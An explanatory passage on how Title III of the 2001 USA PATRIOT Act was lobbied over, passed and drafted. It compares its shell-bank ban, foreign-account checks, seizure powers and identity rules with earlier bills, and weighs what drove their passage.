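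### What the banks and their allies asked for

The Wall Street Journal observed that the attacks had made it "all but impossible for lawmakers to be seen as actively opposed". Banks had fought similar bills for two years, but now they declared support for the aim and worked on the wording.

Citigroup wanted to soften the ban on accounts for shell banks. Its lobbyist on the issue, Richard Small, had written the "Know Your Customer" proposal at the Federal Reserve three years earlier and now ran Citibank's anti-money-laundering department. He asked for an exception for any shell bank affiliated with a financial services company. In a news story reposted by Rave Radio, an anonymous congressional source pointed out that a shell bank could qualify by setting up a shell corporation and counting that as its affiliate. In These Times' *Shell Game* quoted another anonymous source, a congressional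 staff member, who said the exception would make the ban "meaningless".

These sources had taken a side in the dispute, but they were right about the wording. Under such an exception, the owner of Hanover Bank in Ireland could have kept moving money through New York by registering a finance company in Antigua.

The big banks also asked for the Treasury to have the power to exempt US banks from the closer checks on foreign banks from countries with weak money-laundering laws, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Narco News. Citigroup, J.P. Morgan Chase and the American Bankers Association asked Congress to leave some details to the Treasury instead of writing them into the law. Levin accused some banks of paying "lip service" to reform while trying to derail it in the House. Edward Yingling of the bankers' association answered, "All we're trying to do is make it as workable as possible."

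The banks did not get the exception that Citigroup wanted. Both chambers' bills let a US bank serve a shell bank only if the shell bank was affiliated with a bank or credit union that had a physical presence somewhere, and the same authority supervised both. This exception covered a large bank's branch that existed only on paper, but not Hanover, which had no such parent.

The House bill had applied the ban only to banks and other institutions that take deposits. In the final talks, negotiators extended it to securities firms. Levin explained in his floor statement in the Congressional Record (2001) that this was to stop a bank from moving its shell-bank clients to an affiliated stockbroker.

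The banks did better on the details. The House bill told the Treasury to specify the "reasonable steps" a bank must take to ensure that a legitimate foreign bank did not let a shell bank use its account. The final text also gave banks 60 days to close accounts covered by the ban. Levin suggested that a US bank could ask each foreign bank to certify that no shell bank used its account, and rely on the answer unless it had evidence against it. On that reading, Harris would have sent Standard Bank a form. If Standard Bank had signed it falsely, Harris would still have complied as long as it knew nothing to the contrary.

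The House bill also responded to an old complaint from bankers, at least in words, by aiming to cut the number of cash reports that investigators did not need. Jimmy Gurulé, the Treasury's under secretary for enforcement, told a bankers' conference on 22 October that many of these reports were unnecessary and hindered investigators. The dissenters on H.R. 3886 had made much the same argument in 2000. The House committee also accepted an amendment from Ken Bentsen, a Texas Democrat, to protect banks from punishment for reporting too much. This made sense for banks but somewhat worked against the aim of reducing reports.

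At the same conference, John Byrne, who had spoken for the bankers' association that summer, said of the legislation, "We don't have any concerns." He particularly liked that bankers would have up to six months to comment while the Treasury wrote its regulations. Small institutions may have been even less worried. In *Money Laundering Moving Quickly Through Congress* (2001), CU Times told credit unions that the bills should have little effect on their reporting duties.

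Byrne's remark could mean that the banks had won enough, or that they saw no point in complaining six weeks after the attacks. The law's text partly supports both readings. The banks lost on the ban but gained a second chance to influence much of the rest, this time at the Treasury and out of public view.

The other organised concern was taxes. Dick Armey of Texas, the House majority leader, thought that countries should compete to offer the lowest tax rates, and some conservatives feared that the Treasury would use its new powers against tax havens. This concern had apparently already affected the drafting, because H.R. 3004 dropped the tax factors that H.R. 3886 had told the Treasury secretary to weigh. Its list refers to special "regulatory" advantages and to an "offshore banking or secrecy haven", without mentioning taxes. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, still wanted firmer assurances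 that low taxes alone could not put a country on a blacklist, but he voted for the bill.

### Forty minutes in the House

The House took up H.R. 3004 on 17 October under a procedure meant for bills with wide support, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Oxley and LaFalce, who both supported the bill, each controlled half of the debate time. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, had an amendment requiring the government to report on how the hijackers got their credit cards. She could only ask for it to be added later, in a conference where members of the two chambers would settle the final text, but that conference never took place.

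Much of the anger in the debate was about a measure that House leaders had removed from the bill the night before the vote, after heavy lobbying by the card industry, including Visa and MasterCard. The measure, which the committee had approved, would have stopped Internet gambling businesses from taking payment by credit card, cheque or electronic transfer from American banks. The FBI had told the committee that online gambling was a major route for money laundering. LaFalce gave other reasons for the removal, saying that the administration opposed the language, the Senate bill had nothing like it, and members had not properly discussed it.

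Leach called the removal "an affront to the committee", according to the Congressional Record's *Financial Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001). The removal pleased the delegate from the US Virgin Islands, which hoped to earn money from online gambling.

Some members seem to have misunderstood what the bill contained. In her written statement, Sheila Jackson-Lee of Texas praised it for banning card payments to illegal gambling sites, but that ban was no longer in the bill. Marge Roukema of New Jersey seems to have told the House that the provision she had written against smuggling cash had been removed, but it is section 101 of the printed text. With so little time, members were probably relying on summaries and on their party leaders.

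The one vote against H.R. 3004 was Ron Paul's. Bob Barr and Walter Jones, who had signed his dissent in 2000, now voted yes. Paul put his objections in a written statement:

- The bill was "a laundry list of dangerous, unconstitutional power grabs", and the public had already rejected many of them when the stated purpose was fighting drugs or white-collar crime.
- It extended SARs to stockbrokers, although in his view the reports had done little to help catch criminals.
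- Investigators would waste time on innocent people whose finances merely looked unusual.
- It would help the OECD to bully countries with low taxes.

Paul did want the government to seize terrorists' money, and suggested more treaties under which countries help each other's investigators. His first point fairly described the bill's origins, since its supporters also said that much of it came from the previous Congress. Its drafters had therefore designed many of the measures for other crimes, though that doesn't make the measures wrong. Outside Congress, the conservative activist Paul Weyrich similarly complained that banks would face more regulation while the government learned nothing more about "what terrorists are thinking and doing".

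In a news report from that week, which the Media Awareness Project reposted as *Critics Frantically Try To Weaken Bills Aimed At Money*, another critic of the Treasury's new powers said that giving one man so much power with so little guidance raised "serious constitutional concerns". Gramm had made a similar point in September, but nobody took it up in the House debate.

### Anthrax and the merged bill

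An envelope that appeared to contain anthrax had reached Daschle's office that week while 40 of his staff were there. BenefitsPRO, a trade publication, expected the quarantine to slow work on both bills. By the morning of the House vote, about 100 people were queuing for tests outside the Capitol physician's office. House leaders decided to finish the day's business and then close until Tuesday, 23 October, so teams could check the buildings.

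LaFalce had hoped to finish before they left. He wanted the two chambers to appoint negotiators at once, meet on the House side if Senate offices were closed, and send Bush a finished bill that afternoon. Armey said he would be happy to take up the bill if it arrived in time, but it didn't.

Staff kept reconciling the texts while members were away, so the anthrax letter probably delayed the bill by days rather than weeks. Leahy blamed House leaders for the delay, arguing that Congress would have finished the week before if they had asked for a conference when they passed their anti-terrorism bill. The letters may also have made members more anxious to pass something, but the debate record does not show it.

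Late that week House and Senate leaders agreed on the outline of a single bill. The House accepted the money-laundering rules, and the expanded surveillance powers would expire after four years. Leahy says the House leaders then broke a promise to hold a conference. They put the agreed text into a new bill, H.R. 3162, which the House passed on 24 October.

The vote was 357 to 66, according to the U.S. State Department's *Congress Approves Anti-Money Laundering Measures* (2001). Only Paul had voted against the banking rules as a separate bill a week earlier, so most of the other opponents were probably objecting to the surveillance powers.

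The Senate had one day with the merged bill, and any amendment would have sent it back to the House. The time agreement for 25 October allowed a total of just over five hours for the whole Act, including 20 minutes for Sarbanes and ten for Levin. Leahy opened by saying there was "no question" that the Senate would pass the bill that day. He also complained that Ashcroft had still not answered written questions senators had sent him weeks earlier.

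The informal talks also left less explanation of the text than usual. They produced no conference report, which would normally explain what the negotiators agreed and why, and the Senate Banking Committee had sent its bill to the floor without a written report. Levin tried to fill the gap in his floor statement, saying, for instance, that banks should read the exception for affiliated shell banks narrowly and use "restraint and common sense". A regulator or judge can consider his statement, but it carries less weight than a report on behalf of both chambers.

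Bush signed the Act the next day, with Oxley in attendance. The House Financial Services Committee's *President Signs Anti-Terrorist Financing Legislation* (2001) credits Oxley with writing the money-laundering part. The day before the signing, Levin had told the Senate that he had written many of that part's main provisions.

### The clause for ending Title III

Title III has its own review clause, section 303, but it is much weaker than the time limit on the surveillance powers, which were to lapse after four years unless Congress voted to keep them. Under section 303, Title III stays in force unless Congress votes to end it.

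The design came from the Senate committee's bill, S. 1511. According to the Congressional Research Service summary, the Act would end after 1 October 2004, the first day of fiscal year 2005, if Congress enacted a particular joint resolution. Both chambers must pass such a resolution, and then either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto. Congress can repeal any law this way at any time.

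Section 303 therefore added little beyond a date, a ready-made text for the resolution and an instruction to consider it quickly. Unlike the time limit on the surveillance powers, it did not force supporters to come back with evidence that the rules worked. To end the rules, critics would have needed a majority in both chambers and a president willing to give up his own Treasury's powers. Congress has never passed the resolution.

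## What does Title III require, and how much of it was drafted before the attacks?

The contents list in U.S. Congress' *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001) shows 46 sections in Title III, and seven of them contain most of its new duties and powers. Four concern foreign banks and wealthy foreign customers: the special measures in section 311, the background checks in section 312, the shell bank ban in section 313 and the seizure power in section 319. Congress took all four from bills introduced before the attacks. The other three cover information sharing (section 314), customers' identity (section 326) and compliance programmes (section 352). These three have no counterpart in H.R. 3886, the Clinton administration's bill of 2000, or S. 1371, Levin's bill of August 2001.

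### Special measures against foreign banks and countries

In the Congressional Record (2001) for 25 October, Kerry describes this part of the Act as "a bill I introduced several years ago". Section 311 does give the Treasury secretary the power that H.R. 3886 had proposed and Gramm had blocked. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–56* (2001), the secretary uses it in four steps:

1. He finds "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a foreign country, a foreign bank, a class of transactions or a type of account is "of primary money laundering concern". He first has to consult the secretary of state and the attorney general. The factors he can weigh include bank secrecy, official corruption, the quality of bank supervision, and evidence that terrorists or organised criminals have done business in the country.
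2. He chooses one or more of five measures. They range from record-keeping, through identifying the people behind an account, to refusing or closing a foreign bank's accounts. He has to consult the Federal Reserve and other regulators, and to consider the cost to US banks and the harm to legitimate business.
3. He puts the measure into force. He can impose any of the first four by order, but he must propose a regulation at the same time, and the order lapses after 120 days unless he has issued the regulation by then. An order of 1 March would lapse on 29 June. He can restrict or close accounts only by regulation.
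4. He notifies the banking committees of both chambers within ten days.

The wording follows section 101 of H.R. 3886, as the House Banking Committee printed it in July 2000, almost clause for clause. Both texts add a section 5318A to title 31 of the US Code, with the same five measures in the same order. The biggest difference is in the third step, where the 2000 bill let the secretary impose any of the measures, including closing accounts, by order and with no time limit.

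At the September hearing, Gramm had asked that the Treasury act by regulation so that people could comment first. He got this for account closures and a weaker version of it for the other measures. He got less on his other request, that those affected be able to challenge the Treasury's findings in court. Section 311 has no challenge procedure of its own, and the statement of purposes only makes the secretary's "broad discretion" subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them.

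Kerry thought the concession to Gramm meant even less than that. He told the Senate that the secretary could still "impose a rule immediately" and ask for comments at the same time. The statement of purposes calls for an "appropriate opportunity for comment" but doesn't specify whether comments must come before the rule.

Several smaller changes broadened the 2000 bill in some ways and narrowed it in others. Under the bill, a US bank might have had to collect "the same information" about a foreign bank's customers as about its own, but under the Act, the information need only be "substantially comparable." The Act adds types of accounts to the possible targets, adds terrorists to the factors for a finding, and, like H.R. 3004, leaves out the tax factors. It also drops the requirement that the secretary consult the secretary of commerce and the US trade representative before making a finding.

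Kerry's explanation to the Senate still included those two officials, so he was probably working from a description of the older bill. He and LaFalce had reintroduced their versions early in 2001, and a few of the other changes may date from then.

### Checks on foreign customers

A special measure requires a decision by the secretary, but section 312 always applies. It requires any US financial institution that runs a correspondent account for a foreign financial institution, or a private banking account for a foreigner, to have procedures "reasonably designed to detect and report" money laundering through the account.

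Title III defines a private banking account as one that requires a minimum deposit of $1 million and has an employee assigned to the client. The firm must take reasonable steps to learn who the named and beneficial owners are and where the money comes from. It must watch the account more closely if the client is a senior foreign politician, or a close relative or associate of one. Raúl Salinas, who had banked with Citibank, was such a relative because his brother was president of Mexico.

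For correspondent accounts, the law adds specific checks only for two groups of foreign banks. The first group has offshore licences, which bar a bank from doing business with the licensing country's citizens or in its currency. The second has licences from countries that the Treasury, or an international body with US agreement, has designated as a laundering concern. For either group, the US bank must take reasonable steps to find out who owns the foreign bank and which other foreign banks use its account.

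Harris Bank would have needed to ask that last question to discover that Hanover was sending payments through Standard Bank's account. But the Financial Action Task Force did not blacklist Jersey in 2000, so if Standard Bank had an ordinary Jersey licence, section 312 would have required Harris to have suitable procedures but not to ask about other banks.

Section 312 comes from section 4 of S. 1371, which Congress widened considerably. The U.S. Senate text of 3 August applied to a "covered financial institution", defined as a bank or savings institution, a credit union, or a US branch of a foreign bank. According to Levin's floor statement in the Congressional Record (2001), the Senate Banking Committee replaced his references to banks with "financial institutions", which under the BSA include securities firms, insurers and money exchanges. The House committee did the same. The duty originally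 covered accounts for foreign banks, and the final negotiators extended it to accounts for foreign brokers and insurers.

At the same time, the duty became weaker. S. 1371 would have barred a US bank from keeping any account for a foreigner without a record naming everyone with a direct or beneficial interest in it. If a foreign company opened an account with $50,000, the bank would have needed the names of the people behind the company, unless its shares were publicly traded. Section 312 does not require those names, because the account is below $1 million. The drafters also changed a duty to "ascertain" identities into a duty to take "reasonable steps" to do so, and dropped the word "prevent" from the aims of the procedures.

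Congress also left the Treasury to define "beneficial owner". Levin warned that some people hoped to persuade the Treasury to accept a lawyer, a trustee or an offshore shell company as the beneficial owner of an account. That would have defeated the purpose of the rule for clients like John Mathewson's, because a bank could have recorded one of his ready-made companies without identifying the person behind it. Levin pointed to Switzerland, where account holders already had to sign a form naming the beneficial owner.

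Some banks also asked whether an account would escape the rule if its balance dipped below $1 million, or if the client split his money between several accounts. Levin compared such avoidance to structuring cash deposits and said Congress meant to prevent it. He also said the duty covered accounts that a bank kept offshore but managed from the United States, which his investigators said was a common practice. The statute is ambiguous on that point, so his statement could matter in a dispute.

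### The shell bank ban

Section 313 forbids US banks and securities brokers to keep a correspondent account for a shell bank. It also requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that other foreign banks don't let shell banks use their accounts.

A bank escapes the ban if it has a physical presence, which means a place of business at a fixed address in a country where it is authorized to operate. It must have at least one full-time employee and keep its operating records at that address, and the authority that licensed it must be able to inspect it. Hanover Bank, which its owner ran mainly from his home in Ireland, would have failed this test. A small bank with one full-time clerk and its records in an Antigua office could have passed if Antigua's regulators were free to inspect it, so the ban does not cover every badly run offshore bank.

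The ban repeats the text of Levin's bill, S. 1371, nearly word for word. So does the exception for shell banks with a regulated affiliate, which Citigroup tried to widen in October. Congress added securities brokers and told the Treasury to define "reasonable steps". Otherwise, it mainly changed the timing, giving banks 60 days to close accounts instead of the 180 in Levin's bill.

### Seizing a foreign bank's money in New York

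Section 319 removes correspondent accounts' protection against seizure. Suppose a swindler deposits $2 million with a bank abroad, and that bank keeps $5 million of its own in a correspondent account in New York. Before the Act, prosecutors could not seize money in the New York account unless the foreign bank was complicit.

Section 319 treats the $2 million as if the swindler had deposited it in New York. Prosecutors can serve a court warrant on the New York bank and take $2 million out of the foreign bank's balance, leaving $3 million. They do not have to trace those dollars to the swindler, whose money may never have left the foreign country.

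The foreign bank has lost $2 million, but its books still show that it owes the swindler the same amount. It has reason to take the loss out of his account, though the law of its country may not allow that. This is probably why Congress added a clause in October that was not in S. 1371. The clause lets the attorney general suspend or end a seizure if US law conflicts with the law where the foreign bank is located.

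Normally only the depositor can contest the seizure. The bank can do so if the government accuses the bank itself of wrongdoing, or if the bank had already paid the depositor back. If the bank had returned $1.5 million to the swindler before the seizure, the law would treat it as the owner of that amount and let it contest that part. S. 1371 contains these rules in almost the same words.

The rest of section 319 concerns records:

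- The Treasury or the attorney general can subpoena a foreign bank for records about its US correspondent account. The October text adds records kept abroad about deposits into the foreign bank.
- The US bank must keep the names of the foreign bank's owners, and of a person in the United States who can accept legal papers for it.
- If the foreign bank neither obeys the subpoena nor challenges it in a US court, officials can order the US bank to end the relationship within ten business days. A US bank that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.
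- When a bank regulator asks for information about a customer or the bank's compliance, the US bank has 120 hours to produce it. S. 1371 had allowed 48 hours.

A foreign bank that wants to keep its access to dollars therefore has to answer US subpoenas, even for records held in a country with strict bank secrecy. This gave investigators some chance of getting the kind of document Mathewson had kept in the Cayman Islands.

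### Sharing information

Banks had long complained that they sent reports to the government and heard little back. Section 314 required the Treasury to write regulations within 120 days that would encourage investigators to give banks the names of people they reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. Under the 2002 regulation, investigators send names to FinCEN, which passes them to financial firms. The firms search their records and report any match. They can use the names only to identify and report possible terrorism or money laundering.

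The second part of section 314 lets financial firms share suspicions with each other once they have notified the Treasury. Suppose a bank closes a charity's account because it suspects that the money goes to an armed group, and the charity applies to another bank. The second bank can ask the first what happened. If both banks followed the rules, the charity cannot sue them for sharing the information or for not telling it that they did. Banks could hardly have shared such information freely without this protection. But several banks might turn away an innocent charity without it ever learning why.

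The Treasury must also publish an analysis of suspicious activity at least twice a year. This might help banks write more useful SARs, but it doesn't make agencies act on particular reports, such as those Texas Commerce Bank filed in the 1990s.

### Identity checks and compliance programmes

Section 326, which applies to ordinary customers, gave the Treasury and the financial regulators a year to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standards had to include procedures for verifying a customer's identity and checking it against government lists of terrorists. The Treasury also had six months to recommend ways to identify foreign nationals as reliably as U.S. nationals, including an identification number similar to a Social Security number.

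The resulting rule, which came out in 2003, requires a bank to collect at least four things before it opens an account for an individual:

- name
- date of birth
- address
- identification number, which for an American is a taxpayer number and for a foreigner can be a passport number

The bank then has to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. It can look at a document such as a driving licence, or check the details against another source such as a credit bureau.

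Section 352 requires every financial institution to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal policies, training and an audit. The Treasury had previously demanded such programmes mainly from banks. Before, a firm had no duty to run one until the Treasury wrote a rule for it, but from April 2002 it would have to unless the Treasury exempted it. The power to exempt mattered because the BSA's definition of a financial institution extends to pawnbrokers and travel agencies. Congress also told the Treasury to take account of a firm's size, location and activities.

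Levin credited Oxley with section 326 and Sarbanes with section 352. Their committees had worked on these sections for only a few weeks. The House bill's contents list (U.S. Congress) also includes a section on compliance programmes, so both chambers had decided to extend the programmes beyond banks.

### How much of the text was old?

Title III opens with a list of findings, the first of which is identical to the first finding of H.R. 3886 except for an added comma. The finding does not mention terrorism. It cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that money laundering amounts to between 2 and 5% of the world's economic output, or at least $600 billion a year, and calls this money the "financial fuel" of international crime.

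Congress mentioned terrorism in the findings that follow. The second, which is new, describes laundering and weak financial transparency as "critical to the financing of global terrorism". The third reuses a sentence from 2000 about launderers who exploit legitimate banks, and adds "the financing of crime and terrorism". H.R. 3886 had mentioned terrorists once, in a list between narcotics dealers and arms smugglers. None of the findings estimates how much money terrorists use, and the $600 billion figure doesn't indicate the amount.

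The operative text was reused in the same way. When Levin introduced S. 1371 on 3 August, a summary in the Congressional Record (2001) gave four examples of the bill's contents: the shell bank ban, the closer checks, the seizure power and the addition of foreign corruption to the crimes that can lead to a US laundering case. On 25 October, he listed the provisions he had written for the final Act, starting with the same four.

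| Section of Title III | Earlier text | Main changes by October 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 311, special measures | H.R. 3886, section 101 | Orders lapse after 120 days without a regulation; restricting or closing accounts needs a regulation; no tax factors |
| 312, checks on foreign accounts | S. 1371, section 4 | Covers all financial institutions; no general record of beneficial owners |
| 313, shell bank ban | S. 1371, section 4 | Covers securities brokers; takes effect after 60 days instead of 180 |
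| 315, foreign corruption | S. 1371, section 3 | Fraud against a foreign government removed; several US crimes added, including computer fraud |
| 317 and 318, foreign launderers and foreign banks | S. 1371, sections 5 and 6 | Almost none |
| 319, seizure and records | S. 1371, section 11 | Attorney general can halt a seizure; 120 hours to produce records instead of 48 |
| 325, concentration accounts | S. 1371, section 8 | Treasury may write rules, but does not have to |
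| 351, 353 and 355, reporting and penalties | H.R. 3886, sections 201 to 203 | Headings unchanged |
| 371, bulk cash smuggling | Proposals of 2000 and August 2001 | Entered through H.R. 3004 |
| 314, 326 and 352 | Nothing in H.R. 3886 or S. 1371 | New |

(A concentration account is a bank's internal account that pools money from many customers, which can hide whose money is moving. Section 353 strengthens geographic targeting orders, with which the Treasury can demand extra reports from firms in a particular area. It lets them last 180 days instead of 60.)

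By this count, at least 11 of the 46 sections have a clear predecessor in H.R. 3886 or S. 1371, or 12 including the ban on smuggling cash. The 11 include the powers that Gramm and the bankers had blocked in 2000, while many of the other sections order a study, adjust a definition or raise a penalty.

Having text already written also saved time. By early October, sections 311 to 314 already had their final numbers in a Senate draft. The House and Senate bills were similar enough on the main points for staff to merge them within days.

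Besides sections 314, 326 and 352, the provisions with no counterpart in either older bill include these:

- Section 316 lets people contest the confiscation of property that the government links to international terrorism, although a court may accept evidence that the normal rules exclude. This partly met Gramm's first condition in September. But he had spoken of a frozen account, which isn't yet a confiscated one, and he had also wanted compensation.
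- Section 327 makes regulators consider a bank's record against laundering before they approve certain mergers.
- Section 328 tells the Treasury to press foreign governments to keep the sender's name on wire transfers.
- Section 356 required the Treasury to propose rules for SARs from securities brokers by 1 January 2002.
- Section 358 lets the Treasury pass SARs to intelligence agencies.
- Section 359 brings informal money-transfer networks explicitly under the BSA.
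- Sections 361 and 362 give FinCEN a basis in statute and order it to build a secure network for electronic reports.

Some of these additions were new only as legislation. For example, regulators had already discussed requiring reports from brokers, and the Treasury had created FinCEN eleven years earlier. The additions most specific to terrorism, sections 316 and 358 and parts of section 314, mostly concern what the government may do with property or information. The main restrictions on foreign banks came from investigations of drug money, fraud and corruption.

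Congress dropped a few proposals between August and October. S. 1371 would have made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to lie to a financial institution about a customer's identity, but no section of Title III has that purpose. Congress also dropped the duty to record the beneficial owners of every foreign account. These omissions are evidence against the idea that Congress simply passed the toughest version available after the attacks.

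### Was it the 1998 rule again?

Ron Paul told the House in October 2001 that the public had already rejected many of the measures in H.R. 3004. In its strongest form, this complaint is that Title III revived the withdrawn "Know Your Customer" rule wholesale. The rule would have given banks five duties towards every customer, which makes the claim fairly easy to check:

| Duty in the 1998 draft | Title III, ordinary customers | Title III, foreign private banking clients |
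|---|---|---|
| Establish the customer's identity | Yes, when the account opens (section 326) | Yes, including beneficial owners (section 312) |
| Find out where the money comes from | No | Yes (section 312) |
| Work out which transactions are normal | No | Not expressly |
| Watch for transactions that don't fit | Not expressly, though section 352 requires internal policies | Yes, through procedures to detect laundering (section 312) |
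| Decide whether to file a SAR | Already required of banks since 1996 | Already required of banks since 1996 |

The claim is wrong for ordinary customers. The 1998 draft would have required a bank to have a system for noticing when a customer earning $3,000 a month received $40,000 from abroad. Section 326 requires the bank to know the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, which don't help it judge whether the $40,000 is unusual.

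The 1998 draft also covered the people behind trusts and closely held companies, whereas the 2003 rule generally covers only the person or company that opens the account. If one of Mathewson's companies had opened an account in New York under the 2003 rule, the bank would have had to verify that the company existed, but normally not find out who was behind it.

The critics have a better case when it comes to wealthy foreigners, because section 312 applies to them most of what the 1998 draft would have required for everyone. Section 312 had broad support in 2001, perhaps because the people it affected could not vote in American elections.

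A subtler version of the complaint is that Title III encourages banks to profile customers without requiring it. Section 352 requires internal policies, and since 1996 banks have had to report payments that are out of character for a customer. An examiner could reasonably ask how a bank's policies enable it to notice such payments, and a customer profile is the obvious answer. Many institutions already kept informal profiles before the attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering*, and for them the new law gave the practice firmer support.

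Title III went further than the 1998 rule in one respect, because sections 326 and 352 apply to financial institutions generally. That largely answered the bankers' objection that customers would move to stockbrokers. Title III did much less to address privacy advocates' worry that banks would exploit the data they collected. Section 314 restricts how a firm can use the names it receives from the government, but not how it can use what it learns from its own customers.

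## Which mattered most: the attacks, the ready text or the change of Senate control?

Without the attacks, Congress would probably not have passed anything as broad as Title III. The older bills supplied much of its content. Democratic control of the Senate mainly affected how strict the title was and whether it was included in the anti-terrorism bill. These judgments can't be tested directly, but the record from 2000 and 2001 and other bills that followed a national shock give some idea of what would have happened without each factor.

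### Windows and focusing events

The usual theory of such moments comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon describes three streams that run mostly independently of each other. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, pressure from organised interests and who holds office. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three.

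Kingdon thought that solutions often exist before governments find a problem for them to solve. In a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, he writes that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that advocates need to have solutions ready because attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

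Levin fits this description well, because he had his bill and his evidence before anyone outside banking cared much. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the theory is meant for problems that people can see in more than one way, and that fits too. In 2000 the supporters of H.R. 3886 talked about drug money and Russian corruption while its opponents talked about privacy and low taxes, but after the attacks almost everyone talked about terrorists.

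But Kingdon's theory doesn't settle which cause mattered most, because a change in politics can open a policy window just as a new problem can. One may therefore have opened in June 2001, when Sarbanes took over the Banking Committee. The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards. H.R. 3886 addressed a recognised problem and had a finished text and the president's support, but it still died. A follower of Kingdon can reply that the politics weren't right, but that reply risks being circular if the only evidence for it is that the bill failed. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats such failures as a separate puzzle and asks why governments take up some policies but never adopt them.

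Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studies the shocks themselves. He calls them focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The attacks of 11 September clearly qualify. The Bank of New York affair of 1999, which produced bills but no law, is a weaker case because the money had been moving for some time and few Americans could say how it had hurt them.

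Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, argues that even an event as large as the attacks does not automatically lead to new policy. He writes that terrorism was already familiar to specialists, and that the attacks created an opportunity for changes based largely on existing ideas, though he finds some innovation in cockpit security. Title III closely fits this pattern of relying on existing ideas, down to the wording of sections 311 and 313.

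A shock can also help pass a proposal that has little to do with it. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland gives the example of Congress moving the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. He argues that the attacks gave little reason for the move, because the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well. He also argues that the new emphasis on terrorism left the country worse at handling natural disasters.

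The Scholars Strategy Network's claim that Congress passed the whole PATRIOT Act "without any real analysis" is about half right for Title III. Levin's staff had analysed correspondent banking in great detail, but to understand fraud, drug money and corruption.

### Would Levin's bill have passed without the attacks?

The Congressional Research Service judged that support for the proposals was lacking until the attacks, but it said so in only one sentence of an introduction. That sentence was written in December 2001, when the outcome was already known, and it covers several Congresses at once. It doesn't address whether the summer of 2001 was different from 2000.

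There are reasons to think it was. American Banker's *In Focus* article from that August reported that many observers expected the Treasury's annual money laundering strategy, due in September, to list laws the administration wanted. It also found that some bankers automatically protested any new burden, while others tolerated strict rules because a laundering scandal can ruin a bank's reputation. The Congress also had more than a year left.

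Lawrence Summers, Clinton's last Treasury secretary, attributed the failure of the previous attempt to a lack of time. He told a conference late in 2000 that money laundering "was not a partisan issue" but that Congress had not had time to pass the legislation, American Banker reported. If he was right, a bill introduced in August 2001 had a much better chance than one that the administration sent over in March of an election year. But Summers was asking the next Congress to pass the same plan, so he had a reason not to blame anyone in particular. Gramm had also said that time ran out, but he was one of the people who could have prevented that.

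Levin's bill would still have had to pass four points:

1. **The Senate Banking Committee.** Sarbanes was a co-sponsor and now chaired it, so approval was likely.
2. **The Senate floor.** The Democrats had a majority of one, and it takes 60 votes to end a filibuster. Gramm could have delayed the bill or demanded changes, though with Grassley, Kyl and DeWine behind it he might not have found enough allies.
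3. **The House.** The Republican leaders had let H.R. 3886 die, and Armey was wary of anything that might threaten countries with low taxes.
4. **The president.** The position of Lindsey, his sceptical economic adviser, was still unclear.

The House looks like the hardest of these. Its banking committee voted 31 to 1 for a money-laundering bill in June 2000 and 62 to 1 for one in October 2001, so members were about as willing to vote for such a bill before the attacks as after. But House leaders had become much more willing to schedule a vote, and it is difficult to see what except the attacks would have changed that so quickly.

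York makes a stronger claim in *The World That Didn't Change—Much*, an essay on Congress after the attacks. He thinks it "safe to say" that without the attacks Congress would never have approved any of the administration's requests, among which he counts greater authority to track financial transactions. He is probably right about the wiretaps. His reasoning is weaker for the banking rules, because he says much of the earlier opposition to the requests came from Democrats, who had been pushing the banking rules for two years.

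The answer probably differs from section to section. The shell bank ban and the new smuggling offence had supporters in both parties and few open opponents, and they might well have become law during 2002 anyway. The Treasury's special measures were less likely to pass, since Levin's bill didn't include them and they were what Gramm had objected to most. No bill included section 326's identity checks, and after 1999 few members would have wanted to be the first to propose them.

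### Would Gramm have blocked it if he had still been chairman?

Gramm could hardly have kept every money-laundering bill off the calendar in October 2001. Bush's Gallup approval rating rose from 51% just before the attacks to 90% two weeks later, and York argues that this pushed open opposition to the fringes of both parties. Gramm had dropped his own outright opposition by late September.

Another vote that autumn suggests that Gramm was prepared to support a security measure he disliked, at least once its passage was certain. On 11 October the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make the country's 28,000 airport baggage screeners federal employees. According to York, Gramm then signed a letter in which 17 Republican senators said they had had "strong misgivings" about that part of the bill.

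As chairman, though, Gramm could have written all his conditions into the committee's draft, whereas as the senior member of the minority he got only some of them. He could also have drafted a new bill instead of starting from Levin's. The banks would have had a more sympathetic chairman.

Not having Daschle as majority leader might have mattered even more, since he had refused to pass an anti-terrorism bill without the banking rules. Under a Republican leader, the Senate might have sent Bush the surveillance powers first and dealt with the banking rules later. Bush reportedly preferred a single bill, which makes this less likely, but there is no sign that he would have delayed the surveillance powers to get one.

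If Gramm had still chaired the committee, Congress would probably still have passed a money-laundering law, perhaps some months later. That law would have given the Treasury less freedom and the banks more, and it might have left out parts of Levin's bill.

### Would Congress have left the subject to the Treasury if nobody had a draft?

The BSA already let the Treasury extend reporting duties and compliance programmes to brokers and insurers without new legislation. But only Congress could create a new crime, let prosecutors seize money from an innocent foreign bank's account in New York, or give the Treasury the power to impose the special measures.

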